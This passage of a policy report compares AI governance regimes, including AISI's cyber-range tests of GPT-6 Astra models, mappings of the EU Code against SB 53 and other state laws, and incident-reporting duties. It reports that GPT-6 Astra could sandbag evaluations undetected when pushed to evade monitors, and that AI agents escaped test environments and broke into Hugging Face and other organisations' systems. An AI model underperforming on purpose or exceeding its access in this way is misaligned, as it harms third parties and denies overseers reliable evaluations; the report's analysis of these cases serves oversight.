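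Other organisations do not always keep their descriptions of the Code current. More than a year after the experts had finished the Code, an OECD analyst added an entry on it to the organisation's policy database on 21 July 2026 and updated the entry a week later. The entry describes four chapters, including one on the safety of models without systemic risk, but the final Code has three chapters, none of them devoted to that subject. The entry also lists key performance indicators, which the chairs had dropped by March 2025, and gives May 2025 as the target for the final version.

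The most serious error in the entry is the legal claim that compliance with the Code creates a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can provide. A regulator in another country who relied on the entry would look for indicators that do not exist and overestimate the legal protection companies get from signing.

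## One cyberattack test judged by different thresholds

Two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated company network the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had ever built, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. The AI Office, OpenAI and a government with a numerical limit on risk could all accept this result and still reach different decisions about the models, because each would apply a different type of threshold.

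### What AISI tested

AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. The new range, Zero Energy, imitates the IT network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing and building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. In an earlier range, AISI deliberately left a route for models to find. Zero Energy has no such route, according to the abstract of the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

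| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about this particular network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have only about a one in 20 chance of such a streak, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate on Zero Energy is probably higher.

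The result is weaker evidence about real companies. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as it usually does, to measure the most a model can do. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so AISI could not learn whether the models would avoid detection or keep their access. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials but started roughly where an attacker with a foothold in the network would.

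Other limits could make the models look weaker than they are, and AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models had no internet access, and that a small network without cloud systems or real users has fewer ways to break in, as well as less to search.

### Four thresholds for the same result

| Threshold | What it decides | Evidence still needed | What follows |
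|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Act's compute threshold | Whether the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities | The amount of computation used in training | The provider notifies the Commission and takes on the duties in Article 55 |
| OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating | Whether the model can carry out certain attacks without human help | Tests on other well-protected targets | OpenAI strengthens its safeguards during development and before release |
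| A systemic risk tier under the Code | Whether the model has reached a level the company defined, allowing for a safety margin | The company's tier and margin, and tests with safeguards on | The company applies its planned safeguards and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| A risk threshold | Whether the expected harm is above a fixed limit | The number of attackers, how often safeguards fail, and how often attacks succeed on real networks | Whatever rule a government attaches to the limit |

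### The compute threshold

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, regardless of how it performs on a cyber range. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but if its training exceeded the threshold, OpenAI has the same basic duties for it as for the two Astra models. To apply the threshold, the AI Office needs OpenAI's count of training compute, which AISI's test does not provide.

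AISI's result would matter more if someone disputed the presumption. If a smaller developer trained a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP that also solved Zero Energy, the Commission could still designate the model as presenting systemic risk, and the test result would be good evidence that its capabilities matched those of larger models. A provider above the threshold that asked for an exception would struggle to persuade the Commission after 12 successes in 12 runs.

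The AI Office could classify GPT-6.2 Astra as a model with systemic risk and still have no objection to OpenAI selling it, because that classification does not stop a release.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model can do, so AISI's result is directly relevant. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as summarised in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

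- It can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them, at all levels of severity and without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new attack strategies from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

AISI says its results support the rating, particularly the second condition. Whether they support that condition depends on what "hardened" means. Zero Energy followed many good defensive practices, but nobody was defending it while the models attacked. Someone who thinks a hardened target needs an active security team could reasonably say that AISI has not yet tested the second condition.

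OpenAI had reached its own conclusion about GPT-6 Astra three months before AISI published. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability, and on 1 September it decided that the model met the threshold. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known software flaws. But OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second benchmark from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. The model again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also defeated the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

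Most of this evidence concerns the first condition, and an outside evaluator's results on that condition were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. GPT-6 Astra did worse on the medium challenges, at 30%, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. These results don't contradict OpenAI's rating, because meeting one condition is enough. But a company that had only Irregular's results might have hesitated to conclude that the model could attack "many" hardened systems.

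OpenAI can still release a model that it rates Critical. It delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, then released the model on 3 September. At first, it limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described the model as its first to reach Critical and the most capable it had broadly deployed. OpenAI had decided that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. AISI's test could not show whether that was right, because AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards.

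OpenAI later gave the same rating to both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the cheaper Sol. AISI's report supports the rating only for Astra, because it does not cover Sol.

### A tier under the Code

OpenAI has signed the Code, so it also has to compare its models with systemic risk tiers for cyber offence. Suppose a company defined a tier as the ability to break into a hardened network, with no planted route, in at least half of all runs. GPT-6.2 Astra would be so far above this tier that the safety margin would not affect the result.

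The margin would matter for GPT-5.6 Sol. It failed every time, but AISI notes that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. A cautious company could decide that a margin for these possibilities brings the model up to the tier despite its score of zero. Another company could decide that the model still falls short, and both could defend their choice under the Code.

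The wording of the tier can matter more than the margin. If the company had specified a network with a security team on duty, AISI's result would not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the tier. The company would have to run another test or allow a large margin for the uncertainty. A tier that specified an attack from outside the network would raise a similar problem, because AISI mistakenly gave the models extra access. AISI plans to run the next version of the range from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold, which would help companies whose tiers specify either starting point.

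Once a model has reached a tier, the company also needs evidence about its safeguards to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In OpenAI's own set of attempts to get around the rules, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and monitoring may stop some of the remaining 8.5%. A company would need to test refusals, classifiers and monitoring together, against people who can keep trying, before relying on them in its Model Report.

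The timing also limited how OpenAI could use AISI's findings. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model at most about a week later, and AISI published after the launch. Since the Model Report is normally due by launch, OpenAI could have included the findings in its first report only if AISI had shared them privately. Otherwise, it would have to add them in an update. In the text kept by Zacherl, the Code does reduce paperwork by letting a company write a single Model Report for several models if it cannot explain the risk assessment for one without referring to the others.

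### A risk threshold

Nobody has set a risk threshold that would apply to these models, so every number in the following calculation is invented, including the limit. Suppose that attackers make 20 serious attempts a year to use a model for a major cyberattack. The safeguards fail in 1% of these attempts, and when they fail, the attack has a 2% chance of success. The expected number of major incidents is then:

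20 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.004 a year

This is one major incident every 250 years on average. If a government's limit is 0.001 a year, or one every 1,000 years, the model exceeds it fourfold. The answer depends heavily on the chance of success:

| Chance of success (invented) | Expected incidents a year | Result against a limit of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0002 | Passes, at a fifth of the limit |
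| 2% | 0.004 | Fails, at four times the limit |
| 10% | 0.02 | Fails, at 20 times the limit |

The model passes if the chance of success is 0.5% or less. AISI's result does not show whether GPT-6.2 Astra passes. The 100% success rate from Zero Energy is not a suitable estimate, because real companies may have security teams and attackers usually don't start with extra access. The real chance could still be 10%, which would fail, or, if defenders are good at spotting intruders, even 0.1%, which would pass.

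The safeguards matter just as much. At a 2% chance of success, the model passes only if they fail in no more than 0.25% of attempts. OpenAI's real failure figure, 8.5%, covers only the model's own refusals. Using it for the safeguards as a whole would give 0.034 incidents a year, or 34 times the limit, but that estimate leaves out OpenAI's other protections, which would lower the risk, and attackers' ability to try again in different ways, which would raise it.

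A developer should assume that attackers can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights anyone can download. If safeguards always fail, the same 20 attempts give 0.4 incidents a year, 400 times the limit. This could soon become a practical concern, because AISI's 2025 tests found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the most capable models. AISI later measured smaller gaps, but warned that these do not predict whether open-weight models will match the most recent advances.

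An average can also hide how failures are distributed. In the example, safeguards might fail independently in 1% of attempts, or there might be a 1% chance each year that someone publishes a trick that lets anyone bypass them. The average is 0.004 in both cases, but in the second, a year in which the trick was public would have about a one in three chance of at least one major incident. A government worried about several attacks at once would need a second limit to cover that risk.

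The government would also have to decide whether to count all incidents involving the model or only those that would not have happened without it. Suppose the same attackers would succeed 1.5% of the time with older tools. The model would then raise their success rate by half a percentage point and add 0.001 incidents a year, which is exactly the limit. OpenAI and Google already use different baselines for biological threats, and a similar difference here could determine whether a model passes.

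The calculation also covers only people who misuse the model. OpenAI treats unauthorised actions by the model itself as a separate route to severe cyber harm. These actions would need their own estimate, because a model that refuses harmful requests could still carry out an attack without being asked.

A risk threshold leads to action only if a government attaches a rule to it. The rule could forbid the release, require better safeguards or just require the company to explain itself. The OECD has no limit to apply, but its automated incident monitor recorded GPT-6 Astra's launch. The AI-generated entry, OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), notes that nobody had reported any harm from the release but that the model could cause serious harm. The OECD states that such entries are not its official view. Such an entry can alert policymakers to a model, but it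 gives them no probability to compare with a limit.

### Translating one threshold into another

These differences would remain even if everyone trusted AISI completely, because moving from one threshold to the next requires information that the earlier one did not. Evaluators cannot infer how well a model attacks networks from its training compute, or how many people would use it to attack real networks from the fact that it succeeded on a simulated one.

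Working backwards from a risk limit to a test score is no easier. In the example, a limit of 0.001 incidents a year allows a 0.5% chance of success against real targets, but nobody knows what score on the Zero Energy range corresponds to 0.5%. The range may no longer help, because both Astra models have solved it in every completed run, so a future model that was twice as dangerous would get the same score.

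The two models still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. Cheaper attacks could lead to more attempts. If attempts rose from 20 to 50 a year, the expected number of incidents in the first example would rise from 0.004 to 0.01, ten times the limit, even with the same success rate and safeguards. A capability threshold based only on whether a model succeeds would not reflect this increase.

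Governments could also agree on every estimate and still disagree about whether to allow a model. A government that accepts 0.01 incidents a year would allow the model in the first example, and one that accepts 0.001 would not. They might have good reasons to set different thresholds. A country whose hospitals run on old software could expect more harm from each incident, and a country with a large security industry could expect more benefit from giving defenders a capable model.

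### What common evaluation methods could fix

Common methods would help most with the first step, establishing what a model can do. AISI, OpenAI and Irregular all found that GPT-6 Astra was much better at cyberattacks than GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's results varied widely between tests. It solved Zero Energy in every completed run, averaged a 59% success rate on Irregular's CyScenarioBench and solved none of the Elite challenges. A regulator that received only one of these results could misjudge the model. Evaluators could at least agree to report the starting access, the defences, the safeguards, the time and token limits, and the number of runs.

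The number of runs affects whether a test can show that a model has reached a threshold. On AISI's earlier range, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. If a company had set its tier at 50%, those ten runs could not have shown whether the model had reached it. AISI also gave some older models 15 runs at a low token limit but only five at the highest, so the comparison was least certain at the limit that gave the models the best chance to succeed.

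National institutes have begun to work on these problems together. In 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran a joint exercise in testing AI agents. The UK institute led the cybersecurity part, and the European Commission participated. The members mainly studied how to run such tests, rather than comparing models. If this work leads to an agreed procedure, the AI Office could accept a British test with more confidence, and a company would have less reason to run nearly the same test twice.

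OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for harmonised rules on transparency and accountability, and for stronger public institutions that evaluate models before release. OpenAI would benefit from following fewer sets of rules, but governments would also get comparable results. For now, AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so nobody can use the range to compare OpenAI with its competitors.

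It is safer for institutes to agree on how to design and report tests than to share a single test. If every government used Zero Energy, a model that had learned its layout could pass without being able to attack anything else. The same contamination problem led OpenAI to build a second benchmark. AISI also expected the range to stay difficult for much longer than it did. Each institute could keep its own private networks and replace them when models start to solve them every time.

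Even with better methods, a failed test may remain less informative than a successful one. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. This doesn't cast doubt on the two Astra models' successes on Zero Energy, since a model cannot fake breaking into a network. But if a future model fails a shared test, institutes will have to ask whether it could not do the task or did not try, and agreeing on the number of runs won't answer that.

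Risk modelling addresses the later steps, from capability to harm. In December 2025, SaferAI, whose researchers had also scored the company frameworks, published nine models of cyber risk. The models divide each attack into stages and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting damage. Human experts and language models simulating experts supplied the estimates by judging what particular benchmark scores would mean for each factor.

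Work of this kind could replace the invented numbers in the calculation above. If two companies used the same risk model, a regulator could see that one had assumed a 0.1% chance of success and the other 2%, and ask both to justify the difference. The estimates would still depend heavily on expert judgement, because there is little experience of attacks by models this capable. If every company adopted the same estimates, they could all make the same mistake, so regulators would need to keep checking the estimates against actual attacks.

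## One company framework for several legal regimes

A developer that sells its most capable models in both Europe and California needs a safety framework for each jurisdiction, and it may also have promised one at the Seoul AI summit. It could write a single framework for all three, because their requirements are broadly similar. But it would have to follow the strictest rule on each subject, which is not always the European one.

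### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "large frontier developer" must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that covers ten topics. A company that has signed the Code would be familiar with most of them, including safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

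SB 53 requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but does not specify where to set a threshold or how much risk to accept. A company could apparently meet the requirement on outside assessment by explaining that it rarely uses any. The "comply with" requirement is stronger, because the state can fine a company that publishes a procedure and then ignores it.

The first of the ten topics is how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". SB 53 doesn't name any standards or require a company to adopt one. OpenAI lists ISO/IEC 42001 and a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, among the documents that inform its approach. The best practices come partly from the companies themselves. Google's framework, for example, cites Anthropic's SB 53 announcement and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework update.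 A company could also cite the Code under this topic, but SB 53 has no clause that accepts compliance with the Code as compliance with California law.

California also defines the relevant risks more narrowly than the EU. A "catastrophic risk" must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes property losses of over $1 billion. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A campaign to manipulate an election would normally fall outside this definition, but harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that the Code requires companies to address.

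### One model under both laws

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the AI Act's threshold. Unless it wins an exception, the company must meet the duties in Article 55. California's SB 53 does not cover the same model, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about twice what this one used.

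The company then uses another 6 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. California counts compute used for reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and other material modifications, so the total of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP makes the model a "frontier model". The company has to publish a framework only if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

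| Training compute | Revenue in the previous year | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $400 million | Systemic-risk duties | No duties for this model |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $5 billion | Systemic-risk duties | No duties for this model |
| 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | $400 million | Systemic-risk duties | A basic transparency report and incident reports |
| 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP | $600 million | Systemic-risk duties | The same, plus a framework and summaries of risk assessments |

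Many models may fall in the gap between the two thresholds. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of frontier AI rules, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, about fifteen models were between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and only three were above. CSIS concludes that SB 53 would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. The law probably covers more companies than that, because companies often keep their training compute secret, and Anthropic has published a framework to comply with it.

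California may change its threshold. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and follow a federal definition where this fits the law's purposes. The department has no specific duty to consider the AI Act's figure of 10^25, because the Act is neither an international standard nor a federal rule. The recommendations go to the state legislature, which would have to amend the law to change the threshold.

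A company that wants one framework can avoid the problem by applying it to every model that any of the laws covers. This would not necessarily make the whole document enforceable in California, because if the company broke its framework while testing the 5 × 10^25 FLOP model, it could argue that SB 53 requires a framework only for frontier models.

### Mapping the duties step by step

To find out whether one framework is enough, a company can map its practices onto the rules in four steps:

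1. List each duty separately. Measure 4.1 of the Code, for example, contains several: defining tiers, making them measurable, allowing a safety margin and deciding whether the risk is acceptable.
2. Match each duty with something the company already does, and record the evidence that it does it.
3. Mark each match as full, partial or missing, and write down what a partial match lacks.
4. Repeat the comparison whenever a law, the framework or the company's practice changes.

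OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, its public document for legal compliance, shows why the third step matters. In it, OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", including independent evaluators. This is probably a full match for SB 53, because it describes how OpenAI uses third parties, but it is only a partial match for the Code. Signatories to the Code must ensure that qualified independent evaluators test each model, unless it is similar to one already considered safe enough or they cannot find suitable evaluators.

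The gap is in the public wording and may not exist in practice. The UK AI Security Institute and Irregular have tested OpenAI's models, and the full framework that OpenAI must give the AI Office may contain a firmer promise. A mapping based only on public documents could therefore find gaps that the AI Office would not.

The same comparison on five subjects shows what a single framework would need:

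| Subject | Seoul commitments | The Code | SB 53 | A single framework needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The point at which severe risks become intolerable | Measurable tiers for each compulsory risk | A description of thresholds for catastrophic capabilities | Measurable tiers for all the Code's compulsory risks, and a stated limit |
| Outside testing | Considered "as appropriate" | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | A description of how the company uses third parties | A promise of outside testing, with the Code's exceptions |
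| Models used only inside the company | No exemption | Not covered | How the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use | A section on internal use |
| Changes | Published with reasons | Review at least every 12 months | Yearly review, and material changes published and justified within 30 days | California's deadlines |
| Publication | Public, without sensitive details | Full text to the AI Office, public summary where necessary | Public, with an explanation of any redactions | A full version and a public version |

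The Code is the best starting point, since CSIS finds that EU rules cover more models, risks and harms than any US state law. METR (2025) drew first on the Code, and second on elements common to existing company policies, for an example framework that any company may copy. But a company that followed only the Code could miss California's duty on internal use, because the Code does not cover models that a developer trains and uses exclusively for its own research (AI Frontiers, *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, 2025).

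OpenAI's wording on internal use may still leave a gap. Its document applies to internal models "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from internal use in general and lists circumvention of oversight as one example. If an employee could use an unreleased model to help make a weapon, California would expect the framework to address that risk.

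Mappings also go out of date quickly. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (November 2025) compared measures from the Code with five companies' frameworks, using version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google's. By July 2026, Anthropic had issued five more versions and Google one, so anyone relying on the comparison now has to recheck the Anthropic and Google passages.

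### What the Oxford study found

The best-known mapping of this kind is *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, from the University of Oxford. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched public documents from over a dozen companies, such as safety frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to each measure in the safety and security section of the Code's third draft. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

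This is good evidence that the drafters did not invent most of the measures. A company that called one of them unworkable would have to explain why several competitors had already described something similar. The overlap is weaker evidence that any one company was ready for the Code, because the five companies could differ from one measure to the next. If fifteen companies each matched only a third of the measures, every measure could still have five matches.

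A relevant passage can also be much weaker than the measure it is matched to. Suppose the Code requires outside testing before a release. One company promises this testing for every new model, while another says it "may consult experts where useful". Both passages are relevant, but only the first comes close to meeting the requirement. Even a firm promise doesn't show that the testing was done, and the AI Office would want to see the results.

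The researchers state that their report does not indicate legal compliance. CSIS goes further and treats the study as support for "meaningful global coherence" in frontier AI governance. It has some reason to do so, because its own comparison found the same four basic duties in all nine sets of rules: assess risks, mitigate them, write a safety framework and publish it. But two companies can meet all four duties and still accept very different levels of risk.

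The Code also changed after the researchers made their comparison. Oxford published the study on 11 July 2025, a day after the final text came out. The third draft had sixteen safety and security commitments and the final chapter has ten, so a company cannot reuse the study's matches without checking them. Some measures kept their substance under a new number, but others need to be compared again.

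That same week, however, Henry Papadatos, who had given feedback on the drafts, argued in AI Frontiers that the final Code went well beyond current practice in several respects. Companies often overlooked risk modelling. They usually compared test results with capability thresholds rather than estimating the probability and severity of harm. No company's framework comprehensively covered all four compulsory risks. Anthropic's policy at the time did not address manipulation, and Meta's omitted loss of control.

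These findings are compatible with Oxford's. Many companies had written something relevant to most measures, but the missing parts included some of the hardest work the Code calls for.

### One framework or several

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a voluntary framework and a separate document for legal requirements. Google apparently has only one public framework.

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, published on 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office's enforcement powers began, explains how the company's two frameworks relate. The Preparedness Framework sets out how OpenAI manages serious risks, and the Frontier Governance Framework builds on it to explain how the company's practices align with the law. The account mentions published test results, outside experts and work with government institutes, but doesn't go through the Code measure by measure or list any gaps.

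The Frontier Governance Framework is OpenAI's complete framework under SB 53, but for the EU it is only the public summary of a longer document. The company therefore has at least three frameworks, one of them unpublished. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for California and OpenAI Ireland for the Code. Material updates go to the Irish company's board and to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

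This doesn't have to mean testing every model twice. The top cyber tier in the legal document closely matches the "Critical" level in the Preparedness Framework, so the same evidence can support both decisions. But the voluntary framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, so OpenAI could apply it to a dangerous model too small for either law to cover.

Covering both laws in one framework has made some definitions less exact. OpenAI uses "systemic risk" for both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic ones, and gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses as an example. An accident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody could meet California's definition but not this example. The example also doesn't reflect the EU's concern with fundamental rights. OpenAI's definition is open-ended, so it may cover both that kind of accident and harm to fundamental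 rights, but the figures don't make this clear.

Manipulation is the clearest gap in the public text. OpenAI describes three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for loss of control. It describes none for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand. Even if that is right, the Code requires a measurable tier. SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation, so OpenAI's section on it could comply with California law but fall short in the EU.

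Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and can differ from the law. The company also maintains a public page, last updated in July 2026, that links its practices to the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima Code of Conduct and other pledges. On that page, Anthropic notes "considerable overlap" between the voluntary frameworks. The page is a useful index, but it covers only the first two steps of a full mapping. It lists related commitments below each group of practices without showing how fully the company meets them.

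Google updated its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026 without adding a separate compliance document. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* supports this choice and argues that Anthropic and OpenAI did not need to create separate compliance documents either. A single document helps outsiders find everything a company has promised. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to check every sentence for legal risk.

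### New York, Illinois and Congress

More US states are adopting California's approach. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its first version differed markedly from California's SB 53, but an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. New York now has the same compute and revenue tests as California, so the hypothetical model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is outside its law too.

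A framework written for California would need some changes for New York. The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" nearly the same ten topics. Large developers must also file a statement about their ownership and contacts, renew it every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. New York's duties apply in addition to those under other laws, so a company can't answer a complaint by pointing to its compliance with the Code.

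New York is still preparing to enforce the law. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for its new oversight office only in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

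Illinois has gone further on verification by requiring an independent third party to audit companies' safety practices. No other US jurisdiction required this when the law was signed on 6 July 2026, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). The framework and audit duties begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). A company could use the same framework in all three states, but for Illinois its wording would need to be precise enough for an auditor to check.

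Congress could pre-empt these laws by replacing them with a federal one. CSIS describes several steps in that direction. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state laws, and in March 2026 the White House recommended federal legislation that would override burdensome state laws. Congress had passed no such legislation by early December 2026, so companies still have to plan for the state rules.

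Anthropic argues that Congress should override state law only if it enacts a rigorous federal regime, and then only for the functions that regime covers. A weaker federal law could remove California's requirements from a company's combined framework. The company would still need the European parts for models it sells in the EU, but it could limit the framework to those models.

### Whether legal force weakens the promises

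SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework but sets no minimum level of safety for that framework. This gives companies a reason to prefer vague wording, such as a promise only to "consider" pausing. If companies keep ambitious promises in voluntary documents and put only the minimum in their legal ones, regulators will have less to enforce.

The separation at OpenAI and Anthropic makes this possible. OpenAI describes its legal document as designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", and its announcement says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The company can drop one of those extra practices without changing the document that California requires it to follow.

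Supporters of the law reply that it stops companies from weakening their commitments unnoticed. Anthropic wrote when it published its compliance framework that SB 53 ensures commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also argues that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. Under the law, a large developer must publish and justify material changes to its framework, and it must not mislead the public about whether it follows the framework.

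This protection is limited. SB 53 requires a company to justify a change, but does not require the state to agree with the reasons. The rule also covers only the document that serves as the company's legal framework. Anthropic gave its reasons when it rewrote its voluntary policy in February 2026, but SB 53 probably did not require this, because the company already had a separate legal framework.

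Still, SB 53 applies to some statements in the voluntary documents, because it also prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. If a company claimed to follow a voluntary safeguard that it had secretly abandoned, California could have a case, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

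So far, the legal documents have been more than shortened versions of the voluntary ones. OpenAI's legal document gives a much lower figure for severe harm than its Preparedness Framework does. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber offence and manipulation, neither of which is among the thresholds in its voluntary policy. Google, which has a single framework, strengthened its security standard in April 2026, after SB 53 took effect. Three companies are too few to rule out a gradual decline, and a wider list of risks can hide weak commitments. For example, OpenAI's section on manipulation names the risk but doesn't define a level at which the company must act.

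The Code protects better than SB 53 against companies weakening their own frameworks, because signatories have to meet the Code's measures as well as their own promises. If OpenAI removed a tier for biological weapons from its framework, California could ask for a justification, while the AI Office could object that the framework no longer follows the Code. A company that sells only in the United States faces no such minimum, and its SB 53 framework could become vaguer each year as long as it explained every change.

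## Reporting one incident to several authorities

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left a test environment and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies have signed the Code and published frameworks to comply with California's SB 53. They therefore had to work out which authorities to tell, how soon and in how much detail.

### What the companies disclosed

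OpenAI's agents compromised part of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company did not intend to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The agents obtained limited private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform, and got into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customers' data.

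Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and disclosed it publicly the next day.

Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of the runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The most serious case exposed several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic did not name any of the three, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

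There may have been another case, in January 2026. An unsigned web article, *Anthropic Discloses Fourth Incident of Unsanctioned Claude Access to Live Systems*, reports that Anthropic disclosed it later.

### What each instrument asks for

Commitment 9 of the Code covers serious incidents (text kept by Zacherl). SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", which the law firm O'Melveny divides into four kinds. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), explains the deadlines. OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* offers governments 29 criteria for describing an incident.

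| | What is reportable | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code, Commitment 9 | Serious incidents in which the company's model was directly or indirectly involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No duty to publish the report |
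| SB 53 | Tampering with or theft of model weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an authority such as the police | Exempt from public records requests; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
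| OECD incident framework | Each government decides | Each government decides | Each government decides | Each government decides |
| Seoul commitments and Hiroshima Code of Conduct | No agreed definition of an incident | None | Home governments (Seoul); other developers, governments and researchers (Hiroshima) | Largely the company's choice |

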